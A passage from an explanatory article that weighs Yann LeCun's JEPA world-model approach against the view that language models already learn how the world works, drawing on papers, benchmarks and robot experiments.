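LeCun accepts that language models are useful. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, Dina reports, he said that they handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. In a September keynote at ECCV, a large computer vision conference, he granted that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins mathematics olympiads (the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 translated the talk in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*). He then asked where the household robot was, when a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while car companies have billions of hours of recordings and still no car that can drive itself everywhere.

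These examples reflect his definition of intelligence, which is how quickly a system can master tasks it has not trained for, and how wide a range of them it can master. By this definition, a high exam score proves little, because the developers may have trained the model for that kind of exam.

He also has an estimate of how much data each kind of learner gets. The public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, and a person would need 400,000 years to read it. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and each carries about one byte per second. The translated talk multiplies this by 60,000 waking hours in the first four years of life, which must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. With 16,000 waking hours, or 11 a day, the sum is

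$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

so his conclusion holds. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye as all that text contains.

But bytes of vision and bytes of text are hard to compare. A child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives about seven billion bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun's own method assumes that most visual detail isn't worth predicting, which suggests that the byte count overstates how much vision adds.

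His other argument is that models can't predict sensor data the way they predict text. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can give every possible continuation a probability. Cameras and other sensors produce thousands of continuous, noisy measurements at a time. Even one of Genie 1's tiny frames can take $2^{9200}$ different forms, too many for any model to list a probability for each.

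Video generators handle uncertainty by sampling one possible future, but LeCun regards this as wasted effort. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frames depend on whether somebody walks in or the light changes. The current frame doesn't contain that information, so a model that generates the next frame has to invent it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from LeCun's former team at Meta, gives the example of a field in which a generator has to place each blade of grass, although only the path of a moving object may matter.

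Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, made the company's case to machine-learning researchers in a July 2026 talk, translated in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. She argued that language models learn about the world second-hand, from what people wrote, so they know the vocabulary of physics but can't predict actual forces. She cited PhysBench, a set of 10,000 questions about physical situations, on which people score 95.9% and the best models that take in both images and text score below 52%. On IntPhys 2, a test of whether a model notices impossible events, JEPA models did better than general-purpose models but worse than people. Her comparisons included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so they may exaggerate the present gap. Gemini 4 Argon's high score on the spatial benchmark ERQA suggests that the gap has partly closed.

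### What is left for language models

LeCun advised the ECCV audience to stop working on generative models and large language models. He was milder in November at a workshop at CoRL, a robotics conference, where he said that researchers should not rest all their hopes on language models, as 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026) reports. The two statements are consistent if he means that language models are good products but a poor research subject for anyone trying to build a machine that acts.

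A language model computes each token in one pass through the network, with no deliberation inside that pass, and makes up for this by writing out long chains of reasoning. LeCun wants the machine to arrive at an answer by searching instead. It should predict the consequences of many possible actions and pick those that come closest to the goal.

Such a machine could still use a language model to communicate. Assran and colleagues connected their video model to a language model with eight billion parameters, and the combined system answered questions about videos as well as any system of its size at the time. They also suggest that people could one day instruct their robot in words instead of the pictures it currently needs. The language model would then handle the request, and the world model would make the predictions.

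### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. "Embedding" is another word for an encoding. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets out the general recipe, which for video works like this:

1. Take a clip $y$, and hide parts of it to get an incomplete version $x$.
2. A first encoder turns the incomplete clip into numbers, $z_x = f(x)$.
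3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into numbers, $z_y = \bar f(y)$. It has the same design as the first, and in some versions the two are one network.
4. A predictor receives $z_x$ and a hint $c$, such as the position of the hidden parts, and estimates the encoding of what is missing: $\hat z_y = g(z_x, c)$.
5. The penalty is the distance between the estimate and the real encoding, $\mathcal{L} = d(\hat z_y, z_y)$. Training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

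For a robot, $x$ is the present frame, $y$ is the next one and $c$ is the action taken in between.

The network never has to generate an image. An encoding that recorded where each shard of a broken cup lands would keep the penalty high, because the predictor couldn't predict those positions, so training favours encodings that leave them out.

### Collapse, and two ways to prevent it

The same pressure can remove all information from the encodings. If every clip gets the same encoding, the predictor can't be wrong and the penalty is zero, which is the collapse described in the first section. In partial collapse, the encodings still differ but use only a few of the available dimensions.

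The older remedy uses a slowly updated target encoder. Only the first encoder and the predictor learn from the penalty. The second encoder, which supplies the targets, follows the first at a distance. After each training step its parameters $\bar\theta$ move a little towards the first encoder's parameters $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1 - m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.999$, for example, each step closes a thousandth of the gap between the target encoder's weights and those of the trained encoder. Training then directly moves only the prediction towards the target. If it could also directly move the target towards the prediction, the model could easily reduce its error by producing the same output for every input. V-JEPA 2 uses this method.

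It works in practice, but nobody fully understands why. A constant output would still give zero prediction error, but training tends not to end up there. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the field's collection of such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and replace them with a direct requirement that the encodings of many inputs form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with the same bell-curve spread in every direction.

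Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so their method, SIGReg, checks it one line at a time. It picks a random direction, records where each encoding falls along that direction, and measures how far the result is from a bell curve. It then averages over many directions. By a theorem from probability theory, a cloud that looked right along every possible line would have the right shape overall. Constant encodings produce a single spike on every line and get a large penalty, while a partial collapse shows up along the lines that cross the flattened dimensions. The full penalty has two terms,

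$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ is a batch of encodings and $\lambda$ sets how much their shape counts.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they could prove that it gives the lowest expected error when nobody knows in advance what the encodings will be used for. If the encodings were less spread out in one direction, error would rise on tasks that depended on that direction.

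Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg doesn't achieve the Gaussian shape in practice. They also argue that it shouldn't, because the prediction term ties the length of an encoding to its direction, whereas the two are independent in a round Gaussian cloud. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. SIGReg does prevent collapse, but the theory of why a Gaussian shape is best looks less secure than it did a year ago.

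### Planning without pictures

Once a JEPA can predict the effect of actions, an agent can use it to plan. It needs a picture of the present and a picture of the goal. The method goes back to control engineering, where it is known as model predictive control:

1. Encode the present picture and the goal picture.
2. Sample a number of possible action sequences.
3. Use the predictor to roll each sequence forward.
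4. Score each sequence by the distance between its final predicted state and the encoded goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, take a new picture and start again.

A robot has to move a cup 6 cm to the right and 2 cm away from itself. Real latent states have hundreds of numbers or more, and these seldom have a plain meaning. In this simplified example there are just two, the cup's position to the right and its position away from the robot. The cup starts at $(0, 0)$ and the goal is $(6, 2)$. The model has learned that the cup slides a little, so each push moves it 1 cm further than the hand goes. The score is the squared distance to the goal.

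| Candidate | After first push | After second push | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm right, then 3 cm right | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | 2² + 2² = 8 |
| 4 cm right, then 1 cm away | (5, 0) | (5, 2) | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| 1 cm away, then 3 cm right | (0, 2) | (4, 2) | 2² + 0² = 4 |

The robot picks the sequence with a score of 1 and makes the first push, 4 cm to the right. This time the cup sticks, and the new picture shows it at $(4, 0)$ instead of $(5, 0)$. If the robot carried out the rest of its plan, the cup would end at $(4, 2)$, with a score of 4. Instead, the robot plans again, finds that pushing 1 cm right and then 1 cm away leads to $(6, 2)$, and reaches the goal. Frequent replanning keeps small prediction errors from adding up.

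With only three candidate action sequences, the robot would need luck to find a good one. In practice, planners sample hundreds, keep the best few, sample new candidates that resemble them, and repeat this several times before the robot moves. Engineers call this the cross-entropy method. How long it takes depends on how quickly the model can make a prediction, which is why LeCun's side cares so much about predicting without generating images.

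### V-JEPA 2 on a real robot

V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the main practical test of these ideas. Assran and colleagues first trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. To make the action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, they froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. Each action was a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

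The team ran it on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, and collected no further data there. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that imitates human demonstrations, and Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they adapted to the same robot data and used for planning in the same way. They tried Cosmos in only one of the laboratories.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
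|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% | – | 60% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% | – | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each figure comes from ten trials per laboratory, so a gap of ten or twenty points could be chance. Chance probably explains why the robot seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping it. Gaps of 50 points or more are unlikely to be chance.

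The difference in speed was larger still. On one graphics card, Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds while evaluating ten times as many candidates, so it was 150 times faster per candidate. A pick-and-place run took 18 actions, or about 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and five with V-JEPA 2-AC.

However, the latent states in this experiment contained nearly twice as many numbers as the colour images they represented. Each frame became a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 in total. A latent state can therefore leave out detail without using fewer numbers than the image. Some of the speed advantage must come from other differences between the two systems, such as Cosmos's much larger network and the many steps its diffusion model takes to produce each prediction.

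People also did the robot's long-range planning, and the model filled in the movements. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead. It was also sensitive to the position of the camera, which the team adjusted by hand until the system worked. Triggs (2026) points out in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* that JEPA doesn't remove the need for training data either.

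### Smaller models and a better encoder

One of two directions in the 2026 work is to make the whole system small and simple. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw pixels, with SIGReg as the only protection against collapse. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that uses a large ready-made image encoder. Both models predict latent states, so the speedup doesn't measure JEPA's advantage over video generators.

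LeWorldModel does best on simple tasks. On Push-T, a simulation in which an agent has to push a block into a set position, it succeeded 94% of the time, against 92% for DINO-WM. On a 3D task with a robot arm and a cube, it succeeded 72% of the time, against 86% for DINO-WM and 84% for a policy that imitated expert demonstrations without a world model.

The other direction is to improve the large video encoder, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2.1. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) contains some of the best evidence for LeCun's view. It compares several frozen video encoders, each paired with the same kind of predictor and planner, on controlling a simulated robot arm. With clean images, both V-JEPA models succeeded almost every time, while VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, failed most of the time. With corrupted or partly covered images, V-JEPA 2.1 completed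 83 of 180 attempts and VideoMAEv2 completed one. On a task the predictors had not trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about nine tenths of their success rate, and VideoMAEv2 never succeeded.

The planner was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the encoders. This supports the claim that predicting latent states produces better representations for planning than filling in pixels does. It doesn't settle the argument with Google DeepMind, because VideoMAEv2 dates from 2023 and is an encoder, not a generator like Genie.

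### A proof and a stress test

LeCun co-authored two papers that appeared in late May 2026 and give quite different impressions of how far the approach has come.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when a network that sees only pictures will recover the variables behind them, such as an object's position and speed. They proved that under certain conditions the best possible LeJEPA encoding is the true set of variables, up to a rotation or reflection. Such an encoding preserves the distances between states, though its axes may not match the original variables.

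The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. In their model world each variable $z$ keeps a share $\rho$ of its value from one moment to the next, and random noise $\eta$ makes up the rest:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\eta$$

LeJEPA's training rewards encodings that stay similar from one moment to the next. A feature that is a straight-line function of the true variables $z$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with its next value, one built on the square of $z$ has $\rho^2$, and one built on the cube has $\rho^3$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, those correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any bending of the true variables therefore lowers the score, and the best-scoring encoding is a rotation of them. Because a rotation preserves distances, a plan that ends nearest to the goal in the encoding also ends nearest to it in the world. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, assuming some standard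 background results.

The guarantee holds only if the variables are independent of one another, their statistics don't change over time, and each follows a bell curve. The paper proves that, within the class of worlds it considers, the guarantee holds for no other distribution. A cup on a table doesn't fit these conditions well, because its height has two common values, table and floor, with little in between, and how it moves depends on whether a hand is touching it. The planning result assumes that the effects of actions are known, so it covers the encoder but not the errors of a learned predictor. It also assumes that the regulariser fully achieves its aim. Das and Chaudhari later found that SIGReg doesn't quite do this, although Klindt and colleagues prove that small shortfalls cause only small errors.

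Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) ran the stress test in *stable-worldmodel*, a set of shared tools for testing world models. They changed the look of Push-T but not the task. The table shows how often three models still succeeded. PLDM is an older JEPA model that needs a more complicated penalty than LeWorldModel does.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
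| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The scores with nothing changed are far below the 94% and 92% on the standard test, so the drops should be measured from the first row, but they're still severe. A new background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from about half to 6%, although the colour doesn't affect how the block moves. This is awkward for an approach promoted for ignoring irrelevant detail.

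Maes and colleagues also found that the size of a model's prediction error hardly indicated whether its plan would work, since the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Bai (2026), a hobbyist, ran into something similar in July in *LeMario*, after rebuilding LeWorldModel and training it on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal, but when the goal was further away it couldn't reliably get him over the first big obstacle. A likely reason is that distance to the goal picture is a poor measure of progress, since getting a run-up can require moving away from the goal.

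Researchers have since tried several fixes. *AdaJEPA* (2026) lets the model keep learning while it acts, so it can adjust to an unfamiliar block or maze. This raised planning success by more than 20% in the best case. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) predicts the whole future path at once instead of step by step, which made planning in four simulated environments much less sensitive to irrelevant visual changes. For distant goals, LeCun proposes H-JEPA, a hierarchy in which one level plans in large steps and another works out the details, which he presented at CoRL as part of his latest work. With H-JEPA, people would no longer have to supply intermediate pictures, as they did for V-JEPA 2-AC.

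### Replies to LeCun

Cosmos took four minutes per action in 2025, but Genie 4 now generates video in real time. That is fast enough for a person exploring a scene or an agent practising in one, but still too slow for a planner that compares many candidates. If each action lasts a quarter of a second, as in V-JEPA 2-AC's training clips, a real-time generator would need 200 seconds to make the 800 predictions that Cosmos made in four minutes.

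A better answer from supporters of generators is to do the searching in advance. An agent can practise inside a generated world until it has learned a policy, as in Dreamer 4, and then act without running the world model. The contrast between pixels and latent states is also less sharp than LeCun suggests in his talks. Genie 2 and Cosmos predict compressed frames and then turn them into pictures. Unlike a JEPA's latent states, theirs must contain enough information to redraw the picture.

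That requirement is useful because a JEPA may discard something that matters. Its training favours whatever is predictable, whether or not it is important. A warning light that comes on without notice is nearly impossible to predict, so training does little to make an encoder record it, yet a robot may need to stop when it sees the light. Conversely, a background that never changes is easy to predict, so an encoder may keep it although it is useless. This would fit the failures on Push-T. A larger latent state can hold more of what a task might need, but *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) shows that it also takes more data to learn well, so no size is best in all cases.

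LeCun's weakest claims are about what language models can't do. Tech Times quotes him as saying that they are "limited to the discrete world of text" and can't predict the consequences of their actions. Argon's Scrabble and balancing tasks count against both claims. Argon relied on other systems for the physics, but it did plan. LeCun could correctly reply that such models still don't learn a new physical skill in 20 hours, but no JEPA has done so either. V-JEPA 2-AC came closest. After training on 62 hours of robot video, it could move a cup across a table in two unfamiliar laboratories when someone showed it pictures of each stage.

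## The case that language models already learn how the world works

LeCun's opponents argue that a network can't become very good at predicting text without learning how the world described in the text works, so a language model already contains much of what he wants to build separately. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces the boldest version of this argument to Sutskever. In that version, text may make other kinds of data redundant, because the part of the world that matters to people is described in language. In a more moderate version, text supplies most of the knowledge and other data fill the gaps, so nobody has to add a separate world model. This version is easier to defend now that most language models also take in images and train in software environments.

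### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

People write about things that happen, so the causes of events leave patterns in their words. A network can predict many tokens from grammar and topic alone, but some depend on more. Sutskever's example is a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. To give the right name a high probability, a model has to infer it from the clues.

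The same reasoning applies to physics. Suppose a student writes that a cup left the hand at half a metre per second, on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.1, and slid 13 centimetres. A model that has learned only that such distances range from 1 to 50 centimetres gives "13" a probability of 0.02 and gets a penalty of 3.9. A model that has learned the relation between speed, friction and distance, $d = v^2 / 2\mu g$, might give it a probability of 0.5 and get a penalty of 0.7. Training therefore pushes the network towards learning this relation.

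The strength of the incentive to learn a law depends on how often the law helps predict text. If it helps with one token in a million, learning it lowers the average penalty by about three millionths, and the network can gain more by learning almost anything else. The network therefore has an incentive to model the world, but the incentive is weak in areas that text rarely describes in detail, and those are the areas that Hassabis and LeCun complain about.

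Defenders of the moderate version respond to this by proposing to add data where text provides too little information. Zhu argues that developers can strengthen what a network has learned about the world from text by training it through interaction. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes one such method, in which a language model predicts what its environment will return after an action, and its reward depends on how well the prediction matches the real result. In a text game about household tasks, the model learned to predict the meaning of the next description without copying details such as item numbers. In a customer-service test, it learned to consider several possible customer replies. Google's strategy of using varied training data is also close to this view, although it relies much more on video.

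Koepke and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained only on text answered questions about pictures or helped to control robots. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models* that earlier studies often found no benefit from naively adding visual data to a language model, and sometimes found that it made the model worse. They argue that developers have to integrate the data properly.

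### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known objection comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and doesn't know English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

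The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with general praise, although it has no idea what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with anything.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to the words. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given.

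Their example about the bear is less convincing now. When they gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, a similar request, its replies were useless, but any current chatbot gives sensible advice. The octopus could learn only from two people's messages, while a language model trains on survival manuals, physics textbooks and millions of accounts of people using sticks. Some models also train on images, so unlike the octopus, they learn from more than text.

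Whether a text-only system can grasp meaning is still disputed. If meaning requires contact with the things that words refer to, good answers can't prove that the system has grasped it. But a robot or an assistant needs correct predictions under any theory of meaning. For that purpose, the octopus example is most useful as a warning about missing information. If nobody ever telegraphed how heavy a coconut is, the octopus can't learn its weight from patterns in the messages.

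### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. They use "world model" in the strict sense of an approximation of the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$. They also showed how to recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

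The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot can push a plastic cup off a table and put it back each time it falls. The robot must first press a green or a red button, which commits it to one of the goals. Green means that it will push the cup hard 50 times and the cup will fall at most $k$ times. Red means that the cup will fall more than $k$ times in 50 hard pushes. A competent robot presses red when $k$ is 10 and green when $k$ is 49. If a hard push knocks the cup off 90% of the time, the robot switches from red to green when $k$ is around 45, and dividing 45 by 50 recovers the 90%.

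The error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ has an upper limit:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. The test with the cup has 101 steps, because the button counts as one and each of the 50 pushes counts as two, the push and its outcome. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, the estimate for the hard push is within 4.5 percentage points of the true 90%, and for the gentle push it is within 3.2 points of the true 5%. But for an accident that happens once in a thousand pushes, the error can be half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can be generally competent without having learned about rare events.

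The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules never change.
- Every state can eventually lead to every other, which rules out a china cup that stays broken.
- The agent observes the full state, so there are no opaque cups that may or may not be full.
- The agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- Its success rate stays within $\delta$ of the best possible on all the goals in question.

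The last condition seems to matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) later extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. Cifuentes also showed that even agents with a much narrower range of goals must contain a model.

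This is a strong result, but it shows less about language models than its title suggests. It would apply to a language model only in environments where the model reliably reaches long, varied goals. An agent that is excellent at managing files must contain a model of the file system, but that isn't evidence that it knows how cups behave. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain a world model. They claim that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

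The theorem also does not favour any particular design, though Richens and colleagues read it partly as a reason to build world models explicitly and cite LeCun's architecture as an example. It does count against the old hope that a general agent could do without a world model, which Rodney Brooks expressed by calling the world its own best model.

### Looking inside the network

A more direct way to check for a world model is to look for one in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games, written only as lists of moves. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. After training, 0.01% of the moves it favoured were illegal. When they excluded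 games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, then tested the network on those games, the rate was still 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the activations. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, against 26% for probes on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also altered the activations so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This test matters because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses a simpler encoding, storing each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

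In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied what a model learns about the real world, which is far larger than Othello and lacks its exact rules. They gave Llama 2, an ordinary language model, the names of places and people, and tested whether a weighted sum of its activations could predict where each place was or when each person died. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the sum accounted for about 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude for places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. It accounted for more than 80% of the variation in dates of death.

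These experiments refute the idea that language models learn only which words go together. But Richens and colleagues distinguish them from tests for a predictive model, because the experiments show that language models represent the state of things, not how that state changes. On Jacob Andreas's scale, Llama 2 has something like a map, and Othello-GPT has somewhat more, since it must update its representation of the board after every move.

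### Taxi routes and orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for such a map in their 2024 paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and got a much less favorable result. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks proposed legal turns nearly every time and usually found a valid route between two points. But when the researchers forced detours by replacing just 1% of the turns, the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds.

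Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned a coherent map. Two routes to the same junction, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, because how the taxi got there no longer matters, while routes to different junctions should allow different ones. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on efficient ones, probably because they had seen more of the wrong turns that a driver has to recover from.

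In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which ought to be easy for a network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation. It did badly, and the formulas that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. Large language models of the time didn't recover the law either when given a few known forces as examples.

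A defender can fairly reply that predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces behind it. Planets follow ellipses, and people made good predictions of their positions long before Newton. The network had learned to reproduce the planets' motions, which was all that its training rewarded, while the test required a model of the forces that cause them. This explains the failure, but it also weakens the general argument for language models, because excellent predictions of text may not require learning the underlying laws either.

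In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training objective is the cause. They trained small networks to find routes on maps with 100 junctions, and had some predict several tokens ahead instead of one. The similarity between a network's internal states should be close to 1 when two routes share a destination and lead to the same next junction. On street maps, it was 0.22 with ordinary next-token prediction and 0.32 when the network predicted four tokens ahead.

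Training networks to predict further ahead also created a new error. Suppose one route in the training data runs from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. A network that also learns to predict the second step can favour going from A to D, because D also leads to E, even though no street connects A and D. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by adding penalties that tie the predictions to the real intermediate steps, which raised the similarity to 0.38. Even so, the networks were far from learning a single consistent map.

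All these networks were small and trained on narrow data. A current language model has been trained on thousands of textbooks that contain Newton's law, and it can write down and apply the law whatever its activations look like. The studies are better evidence of what next-token prediction favours than of the limits of today's models.

### Do text and vision models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that language models, which learn from text, and vision models, which learn from images, form similar internal representations of the world, and that the similarity increases as the models grow. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of people in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with text and images as two kinds of shadow. If the hypothesis is right, the choice between text and video matters less than Hassabis and LeCun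 think.

To compare networks whose activations have nothing obvious in common, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, where 1 means identical neighbours and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher. Ruthardt et al. (2026), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, found that better language modelling also goes with better performance on visual tasks. They joined a ready-made language model to a ready-made vision model and reached 51% accuracy on ImageNet with only 563,000 captioned images.

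Koepke and colleagues found that the comparison can overstate the similarity between language and vision models when it uses few pictures. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a handful of vehicles, so both models match a photo of a car to the same ones because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model matches it to cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to others about the same make. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores between two vision models didn't collapse in this way. They also found that the upward trend levels off with more recent language models. They conclude that text and vision models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

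The choice of measure matters here. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 vision and language encoders share a structure of directions that the usual view misses. But a robot needs details, and two models can agree that a picture shows a cup on a table while disagreeing about how close the cup is to the edge.

### LeCun's version of the hypothesis

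In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun, who also co-wrote LeJEPA, turn the hypothesis into a theorem, in a form that favours LeCun's own approach. They argue that the outcome depends on which pairs of examples a network learns to represent alike. They call two separate descriptions of the same scene "good views". "A mug near the edge of a table" and "someone left their coffee where the cat can reach it" have almost no words in common, so a network that gives them similar encodings has to rely on the scene. Two damaged copies of one sentence are "bad views", because the network can match them by their wording. They argue that next-token prediction also relies on bad views, since the beginning and end of a document share an author and a style as well as a subject.

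The proof assumes that every scene has its own image and its own text, and that the pairs in both kinds of training link the same scenes. Training the image network and training the text network are then the same mathematical problem in different notation, so both networks arrive at the same solution, except that one may be rotated, like two copies of a map with one turned sideways. This holds only if the world has a finite number of states, no image or text leaves its scene ambiguous, training reaches the best possible result, and that result is unique apart from rotation. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets these strict conditions exactly.

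They tested the idea with the score that Huh and colleagues used, comparing text models with DINOv2, a vision model from Meta.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The small model beat one 660 times its size. With good views, it also needed 42 times fewer training examples than next-token prediction to reach about the same score. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), the claim is that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a far larger language model.

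That goes too far. A score of 0.184 means that the two models share, on average, fewer than two of ten neighbours, against about one and a half for Qwen2.5. The lead also held on a benchmark of 5,000 pictures, but Koepke and colleagues used millions. The result also varied between training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, scored only 0.121, although the average of all four still beat every language model in the comparison.

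The training texts also contained some indirect information from images. Each web picture came with its original text and two captions from an AI system that was given the picture. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with a paraphrase made from the text alone, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with next-token prediction is fairer because both networks trained on the same texts, and the gap between them is large.

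Most importantly, the score measures whether a text model and a vision model group the same scenes together, not whether either can predict what happens next. A network could score perfectly by grouping cups with cups and dogs with dogs, even if it had no information about what happens when somebody pushes a cup. Balestriero and LeCun say their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs used as world models, in which a learned predictor takes the action into account.

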